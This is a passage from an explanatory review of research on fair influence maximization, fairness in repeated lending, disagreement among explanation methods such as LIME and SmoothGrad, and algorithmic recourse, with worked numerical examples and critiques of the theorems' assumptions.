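and *N*<sub>c</sub> × log *u*<sub>c</sub> replaces each term when *a* is 0. Lower values of *a* give more weight to poorly reached communities. Consider two communities of 100 people. One plan reaches 80 people in the first and 20 in the second, and another reaches 45 in each. The first has the greater total reach, 100 against 90. The two plans tie when *a* is 0.5, and the equal plan wins for any lower value, at a price of 10%.

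Links between communities complicate the choice, because moving a messenger from one community to another can also affect a third. The paper proves that no welfare function meeting its other principles will always prefer a plan with a smaller gap and at least as much total reach. The paper's welfare functions do always prefer such a plan if the communities have no links to one another.

They applied the method to landslide warnings in Sitka, Alaska, using interviews and voter lists to simulate a network of 5,940 people in 16 communities. Changing *a* narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-reached communities from 26 percentage points to 4, but raised the loss in total reach from 5% to 36%. The loss was smaller when the campaign could recruit more people. In separate simulations, the loss changed by up to 25% when communities differed in how well connected they were, and by less than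 4% when they differed in size.

The algorithm picks people one at a time, each time adding whoever raises welfare most. The authors cite a standard guarantee that this achieves at least 63% of the maximum possible welfare. However, the guarantee requires welfare to start at zero, which happens only when *a* is positive. The most egalitarian settings in the Sitka tests used negative values. Rui, Wang and colleagues later developed a faster method in *Scalable Fair Influence Maximization* (2023). They described the original as limited to networks of a few hundred people, although the Sitka simulation was larger.

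### One round of lending

In 2026, Jabbari and Wang modeled repeated lending, building on earlier work by Lydia Liu and colleagues. Unlike the previous models, theirs includes how decisions change the people they affect. Each person has a single score, and people with higher scores are more likely to repay. Repayment earns the lender a profit and raises the borrower's score. Default costs the lender money and lowers the score. People who receive no loan keep the same score.

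For example, let a repaid loan earn $1,000 and add 10 points, and let a default cost $4,000 and take away 20. The lender breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying, while scores hold steady at about 67%. This creates three categories:

- **Profitable and improving** (80% or more): the lender gains on average, and so does the borrower's score.
- **Investment candidates** (67% to 80%): the score rises on average, but the lender loses money. At 75%, the average loss is $250 and the average gain is 2.5 points.
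- **Unprofitable and degrading** (below 67%): the lender loses money and the score falls.

Jabbari and Wang assumed that the lender's break-even point is never below the borrower's. This assumption rules out loans that are profitable for the lender but lower borrowers' scores on average.

Group A starts with a higher average score than group B. A policy is α-fair if the gap between the two averages after the round is at most α. Without this condition, the best policy is one cutoff for everyone, at the lender's break-even point. According to the paper's first theorem, the best α-fair policy sets a separate cutoff for each group. The argument is that moving loans from lower to higher scores within a group raises profit, and the lender can adjust the number of loans to keep the group's average within the limit.

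The proof has a gap when group A is so far ahead that only a fall in its average would satisfy the condition. The lender could then comply by lending to A's weakest applicants and refusing its strongest, which no cutoff does. The gap disappears if the lender never makes unprofitable and degrading loans, a restriction that Jabbari and Wang adopted for their later theorems.

They proved that, under that restriction, one round of fairness can eliminate nearly all of the lender's utility even when the groups are almost identical. In a simplified version of their construction, each group has 1,000 people, and 990 people in both groups have the same low score and no chance of repaying. The other ten in group A are certain to repay, while the other ten in group B have almost the same score as those ten but only a 50% chance of repaying. Repayment earns the lender $1,000 and adds 1 point to the borrower's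 score, and default costs the lender $1,000 and removes 1 point.

The unconstrained lender funds the ten good borrowers in group A and earns $10,000, which raises A's average score by 0.01 points. Lending to the ten in group B earns nothing on average and leaves their average score unchanged, so it cannot offset A's gain. If α is 0.001, the lender can fund only about one of the ten in group A and earns $1,000. The price of fairness, the share of profit lost, is then 0.9 even though the groups are 99% alike, and it approaches 1 as α shrinks.

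This happens only when the tolerance α is tiny. Once α is slightly above 0.01 points, fairness causes no loss, and the more alike the groups are, the smaller α must be to cause one. The construction also needs two nearly equal scores to correspond to very different chances of repayment, which would be odd for a useful credit score.

### Investment over many rounds

Over many rounds, a loan that loses money today may create a profitable borrower later. Jabbari and Wang studied a simple investment policy that lends to people in the first two categories and continues as long as they repay. Fairness now concerns the gap at the end of the period. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

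1. The lender never makes unprofitable and degrading loans.
2. People in the other two categories contribute more to group A's average score than to group B's, by more than β points.
3. Each of these people defaults with probability at most β / (*N* × the maximum score), where *N* is a large constant.
4. Each repayment cuts the chance of default to a third or less, and people with the maximum score never default.

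Let *p*<sub>fail</sub> be the highest chance of default among people in the first two categories. With probability at least 99%, after sufficiently many rounds,

final gap < initial gap − β/2

and the price of fairness approaches a value of order *p*<sub>fail</sub>, provided that

α ≥ max(*S*<sub>A</sub>, *S*<sub>B</sub>) + β

Here *S*<sub>A</sub> is the total score of group A's unprofitable and degrading members divided by the size of the whole group, and *S*<sub>B</sub> is the same for group B.

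The proof follows borrowers as their scores rise. If at most a share *p*<sub>fail</sub> default in the first round, at most a third of that share is expected to default in the second, a ninth in the third, and so on, for a total of at most about 1.5 × *p*<sub>fail</sub>. Everyone else eventually reaches the maximum score. The early losses are finite and the later profits recur every round, so the losses become negligible. A patient lender with no interest in fairness would do much the same, which is why fairness costs the lender so little.

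With a maximum score of 100 and β and *N* both at 10, the conditions require that nobody in the first two categories has more than a 1% chance of default. Such a borrower is unprofitable only if a default costs at least 99 times as much as a repaid loan earns. Most lenders would therefore have hardly any investment candidates, and the policy would mainly fund people who were already profitable.

The guarantee also allows a large gap to remain. β can be any number below group A's true advantage in the second assumption. If β is close to that advantage, the required α is at least about as large as the initial gap, so the groups would have counted as fair at the start. A smaller β permits a stricter α but requires even fewer defaults.

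A second theorem drops the limits on default and instead has the lender observe many loans to each person before updating the score, so that luck averages out. The gap then becomes arbitrarily small, and the proof shows the price approaching zero. However, the theorem assumes that lending raises every person's expected score, which leaves nobody in the unprofitable and degrading category. It also requires a great many loans, about 370 per person in each round for a 100-round horizon if a repayment adds 2 points and a default removes 14.

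The experiments with real credit scores cover only one round. Jabbari and Wang used FICO scores of people labeled White or Black and found that the tolerance had to be looser than on their synthetic data before fairness caused no loss. They assumed that the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score, so the experiment does not test the model against actual repayments.

Their multi-round experiment simulated a million people over 100 rounds. The investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than three alternatives, including one that maximized immediate profit. But the baseline values in the paper's appendix appear to contradict its assumptions. With those values, the lender breaks even at a 50% chance of repayment, while scores hold steady only at 87.5%. Group B's average chance starts at about 70%, so a policy that lends only where scores should rise would reach almost nobody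 in that group. The appendix may contain an error, or the policy's advantage may come from avoiding harmful loans rather than from investing in group B.

### A single score, known chances and unchanged outsiders

The theorems depend on using a single score, but Jabbari and Wang acknowledged that real decisions use many features, some of which applicants can manipulate. They also acknowledged that equal averages do not guarantee fairness to individuals or smaller subgroups. For example, half of one group could score 90 and the other half 10, while everyone in the other group scored 50. Separate cutoffs also require the lender to use group membership, which the law may forbid.

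To sort people into the three categories, the lender must know each person's chance of repayment. In practice it learns this only from the people it funds. The 2017 lower bound shows how slow fair learning can be, though under a different constraint. The model also assumes that people with the same score are equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to. If the score underestimates group B's chance of repayment, the investment policy may permanently refuse people who would have repaid.

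In this model, the scores of people who are refused never change, so the gap that remains because of them stays constant. In reality, their scores may fall without recent borrowing, or rise if another lender gives them a loan. If refusal lowers scores and group B has more refused applicants, the gap could widen again even while the investment policy works as intended for everyone it funds.

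## Explaining decisions and advising people how to reverse them

An applicant who is refused a bank loan may want to know why and what to do about it. A *post hoc explanation*, produced after a model is trained, describes which input features drove its prediction. *Algorithmic recourse* is advice on the easiest changes that would reverse the decision. Jabbari began publishing on explanation as a fellow at Harvard, and most of his recent papers are about recourse.

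### When two explanation methods agree

LIME and SmoothGrad both explain one prediction at a time. LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, collects the model's prediction for each copy, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to those predictions. The simple model's weights are the feature scores. SmoothGrad measures how steeply the prediction rises or falls with each feature (the gradient) at many points near the applicant, then averages the results.

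Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, a paper with Himabindu Lakkaraju among its authors, proved that SmoothGrad and a simplified LIME give the same scores on average if both draw nearby points from the same bell-shaped distribution. When the features vary independently with variance σ², the score of feature *i* is

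covariance of the prediction with feature *i* / σ²

For example, suppose a model's output is the square of a single feature, whose value is 3. The gradient at a point *a* is 2*a*, which averages 6 over points scattered around 3. The straight line that best fits the outputs at those points also has a slope of 6.

The simplified LIME handles only continuous features and omits some steps of the standard software, such as sorting feature values into bins. The result also requires a model whose output changes smoothly, although the theorem is stated for any function. A decision tree's output is constant between jumps, so SmoothGrad gives every feature a score of zero, while LIME generally does not.

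Agarwal and colleagues also proved that, with enough samples, both methods give similar explanations to similar applicants. The explanations are more stable when the sampled points are more spread out and the model's gradients are smaller.

### The disagreement problem

Explanation methods often conflict in practice. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), a team that included Jabbari and Lakkaraju interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. Instead, they looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the decision.

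The team turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same loan refusal and list these top four features:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt (toward refusal) | Debt (toward refusal) |
| 2 | Income (toward refusal) | Income (against refusal) |
| 3 | Missed payments (toward refusal) | Savings (toward refusal) |
| 4 | Years in job (toward refusal) | Missed payments (toward refusal) |

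Four of the measures give these results:

- **Feature agreement** is 3/4, because debt, income and missed payments are on both lists.
- **Rank agreement** is 2/4, because only debt and income are also in the same position.
- **Sign agreement** is 2/4, because only debt and missed payments are on both lists with the same direction.
- **Signed rank agreement** is 1/4, because only debt matches in both position and direction.

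The other two measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare how the methods order a set of features selected by the user. If the user selects debt, income and missed payments, both measures show perfect agreement, even though the methods contradict each other about income. A single measure is therefore not enough to judge whether two explanations agree.

The team compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models. The methods often disagreed, across different types of model and data. This does not contradict the 2021 theorem, which covers only one pair of methods under matched conditions.

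In an online study, the team showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know how to choose. Both samples were small, but the result is worrying because the participants used such tools at work.

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce disagreement between explanation methods by training models with a penalty for differences between two methods' explanations. This increased agreement on new data, even between methods not included in the penalty, but involved a trade-off with accuracy. Agreement does not show that an explanation is correct, since two methods can make the same mistake.

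### Recourse when the model changes

Suppose a bank approves anyone with a score of at least 10, where

score = income + 2 × savings

and both amounts are in tens of thousands of dollars. An applicant earns $40,000 and has $20,000 in savings, so her score is 8. She could reach 10 by earning $20,000 more or by saving $10,000 more. If every extra dollar is equally hard to find, the best recourse is to save $10,000.

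By the time she has done so, the bank may have retrained its model. If each weight can change by up to 0.5, the worst case for her is a weight of 0.5 on income and 1.5 on savings, which would give her a score of only 6.5. To be accepted even in that case, she would have to save about $33,000 more. *Robust recourse* is advice designed to remain valid if the model changes, where *validity* means that a person who follows the advice is then accepted.

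Kayastha and Jabbari (2024), in *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, written with Vasilis Gkatzelis, tried to reduce this extra cost by using a forecast of the new model. If the bank expects to lower the income weight to 0.75 and leave the savings weight alone, saving $15,000 is enough. But the forecast may be wrong, so they minimize

β × (excess price in the worst case) + (1 − β) × (excess price if the forecast is right)

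The price combines the cost of the changes with a penalty for falling short of approval. Each excess is how far the price exceeds that of the best advice for that case. Setting β to 1 ignores the forecast, and setting it to 0 relies on it entirely.

The problem is hard because the worst-case model depends on the advice. Lowering a feature's weight hurts the applicant if the feature's value is positive, while raising the weight hurts if the value is negative. Their algorithm changes one feature at a time, always choosing the change that reduces the objective most. When a feature would change sign, the algorithm stops it at zero and updates the worst-case model before continuing.

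The three authors proved that the algorithm finds the best possible advice for generalized linear models, a class that includes logistic regression. They described it as the first optimal algorithm for any robust recourse problem. For neural networks, it relies on a linear approximation near the applicant, and the proof does not apply.

*Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026), an independent benchmark, tested the method with β at 0.5 on up to 50 people per setting. On COMPAS data, its advice was valid for everyone under a linear model and for nobody under a neural network. On a credit dataset, it was valid for 100% of people under the linear model and 78% under the neural network. In a separate test on German credit data, all of its advice for a neural network remained valid after the data changed, the best result among seven methods. The benchmark used only one value of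 β, so tuning it might improve the poor results.

Robust recourse also requires less from a person if the model can change less. Kayastha and Jabbari cite a 2026 paper by Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari that limits the combined change in a linear model's weights. In the loan example, if the changes in the two weights can total at most 0.5, saving $20,000 is enough even in the worst case.

### Recourse when people compete for places

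Recourse can also fail when the model stays the same. Suppose a program has 20 places, and 30 rejected applicants improve enough to reach the old cutoff. Now 50 people qualify for 20 places, so the cutoff has to rise. If the 30 only just reached the old cutoff, they still rank below the original 20 and are rejected again.

In September 2026, Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, proposed choosing the advice for everyone together. The decision-maker selects which rejected applicants to advise and what score each should aim for, taking into account how their improvements will move the cutoff. The objective is to minimize

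average cost − λ × validity

Here validity is the share of all initially rejected people who are accepted afterward, and a larger λ gives validity more weight. Everyone has the same budget, and anyone who cannot reach even the old cutoff within that budget receives no advice.

The algorithm first replaces the sharp cutoff with a gradual one, so that small changes in advice have small effects. Because the new cutoff must keep the total number of acceptances fixed, the implicit function theorem gives the rate at which it rises as the advice changes. The algorithm can then use this rate to improve the advice in small steps. Jabbari gives no guarantee that the result is optimal, so the evidence for the method is empirical.

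In the experiments, people advised to reach the old cutoff spent effort but barely improved their chances. Personalized targets achieved the highest validity, but a single higher target for everyone often achieved more validity for the effort required. With a large budget on one income dataset, personalized targets reached 51.4% validity at an average effort of 1.11, while a common target reached about the same validity at 0.61.

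Choosing whom to advise also prevented wasted effort. In one synthetic population, giving advice to every eligible person raised the average cost from 0.148 to 0.223 but increased validity only from 13.9% to 14.4%.

The method assumes that everyone follows the advice. When Jabbari relaxed this assumption on German credit data, validity was 31.2% when everyone complied and 20.9% when half did. Validity fell by about a third, rather than by half, because those who complied faced less competition.

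The number of places is fixed, so every successful applicant displaces someone else. In the 20-place example, if 80 people were rejected at first, validity could not exceed 25%, and reaching 25% would require replacing everyone originally accepted. The benefits can also differ between men and women. On one dataset, the algorithm advised about 84% of eligible men but 67% of eligible women, and the chance of acceptance rose by 23.1 percentage points for men and 11.4 for women.

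### Recourse when equally accurate models disagree

A bank may have several models that are about equally accurate but disagree about particular applicants. This is called *predictive multiplicity*. Advice based on one model may fail if the bank uses another.

Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, a paper from November 2026, treats the problem as a game. One player proposes changes within the applicant's budget. An adversary assigns weights to the models and tries to emphasize those that would still reject the applicant. Each round works as follows:

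1. An optimizer finds the changes with the lowest weighted loss. The loss is higher when a model gives the applicant a lower chance of approval.
2. The adversary multiplies each model's weight by *e*<sup>η × loss</sup>, where η is a learning rate, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

For example, suppose two models start with equal weights and have losses of 0.01 and 0.49. If η is 1, their new weights are about 38% and 62%, so the second model counts more in the next proposal.

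The theorem concerns the *gap*, the total amount that the two players could still gain by changing their strategies. With *n* models, *T* rounds and losses between 0 and *B*,

gap ≤ 2*B* × √(ln *n* / *T*) + average error of the optimizer

With 24 models, losses between 0 and 1 and a perfect optimizer, the gap is at most about 0.25 after 200 rounds and 0.11 after 1,000. The algorithm would need about 508,000 rounds for the bound to guarantee the experiments' target of 0.005. The practical results were much better than the bound guarantees. Excluding one dataset, validity was the same after 200 rounds as after 1,000 in 132 of 135 settings.

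The bound applies to a proposal chosen at random from all rounds, which is awkward for someone who needs one piece of advice. If the losses and the set of allowed changes are convex, as they can be with logistic regression, the average of the proposals has the same guarantee. For neural networks, the optimizer used in the experiments has no known limit on its error, so those results are only empirical. For decision trees, the solver can provide a limit.

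Satisfying every model with one piece of advice can be much harder than satisfying each model separately. For 12 decision trees on German credit data, with a budget of 2, separate advice for each tree could satisfy all of them for 94.5% of applicants, but a single piece of advice could do so for only 53.4%. The algorithm reached that maximum, so its failures came from conflict between the models. Raising the budget to 3 increased the figure for single advice to 90.9%.

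Advice that works on the models used to create it may fail on others. On a dataset called Give Me Some Credit, advice from Jabbari's method satisfied all 24 linear models for every applicant, but it failed every time when Jabbari also required approval from 50 new models. ElliCE, a method designed for a continuous range of models, succeeded 99% of the time. The new models came from the range ElliCE is built to handle, but Jabbari's method did at least as well as ElliCE on new models in four of the six datasets.

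In the same dataset, with 12 decision trees and a budget of 1, people under 40 had a lower success rate than older people. The difference was 6.7 percentage points when averaged over single models and 29.5 points when one piece of advice had to satisfy all of them.

### Recourse that improves only the score

An applicant can sometimes raise a credit score without becoming more likely to repay, for example by opening dummy credit card accounts. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (July 2026), Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, including Jabbari, use a causal graph to separate the effect of advice on the score from its effect on the person's real qualifications. The graph records how a change in one feature affects other features and the true outcome.

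Suppose a score gives equal weight to the number of credit cards and to savings, but only savings affect repayment. Opening cards is easy, so an applicant's best response might be to add 2 units of cards and 0.5 units of savings. The score rises by 2.5, but the applicant's ability to repay rises by only 0.5. The model has become less accurate, and retraining it will change the advice again.

Avasarala and colleagues look for a *stable* model, one that retraining would reproduce after people have responded to it. Their method repeatedly deploys a model, predicts the responses and retrains. They proved that this converges, with high probability and enough data, if people's responses are weak enough:

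κ < γ / (βΛ)

Here κ measures how strongly people respond, and Λ grows as the causal effects get larger and the changes get easier to make. For the loss function, γ measures how sharply it curves, and β, unrelated to the β used with forecasts, measures how quickly its gradient can change. They also proved a limit on the distance between the stable model and the best possible one, and this limit grows with κ.

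In the experiments, the theorem could guarantee convergence only for κ below about 10<sup>−8</sup>, but the method also worked at much larger values. On Taiwanese credit data it converged within a few rounds for every value tested, while on partly synthetic loan data full retraining failed when κ was 5, 10 or 15. A version that took small steps made steady progress on both datasets. The stable models also outperformed a model that ignored people's responses, and the margin grew as κ increased.

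These results depend on knowing the causal graph. The researchers estimated the strengths of its links by regression and generated the outcome scores with a model, so the experiments do not show that the advice would make real borrowers more likely to repay. The method also recommends the same changes to everyone. An ordinary regression could account for this uniform shift by adjusting its constant term, but the paper's model has none, so its other weights have to change.

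### Costs, budgets and compliance

All of these methods measure cost by how far a person's features move. This is convenient mathematically, but it may be a poor guide to the time, money or effort a change requires. The methods also make different assumptions about what people can afford and whether they follow the advice:

| Problem | Measure of cost | Budget | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model changes | Sum of the changes in all features | No fixed limit; cost is weighed against the chance of approval | Assumes the person follows the advice |
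| People compete for places | Straight-line distance between old and new features | The same limit for everyone | Assumes full compliance, with a separate test of partial compliance |
| Accurate models disagree | Straight-line distance in the experiments | A fixed limit, which can differ between people | Assumes the person follows the advice |
| Only the score improves | Rises with the square of the change | No fixed limit; cost is weighed against the gain in score | Assumes everyone follows the advice |
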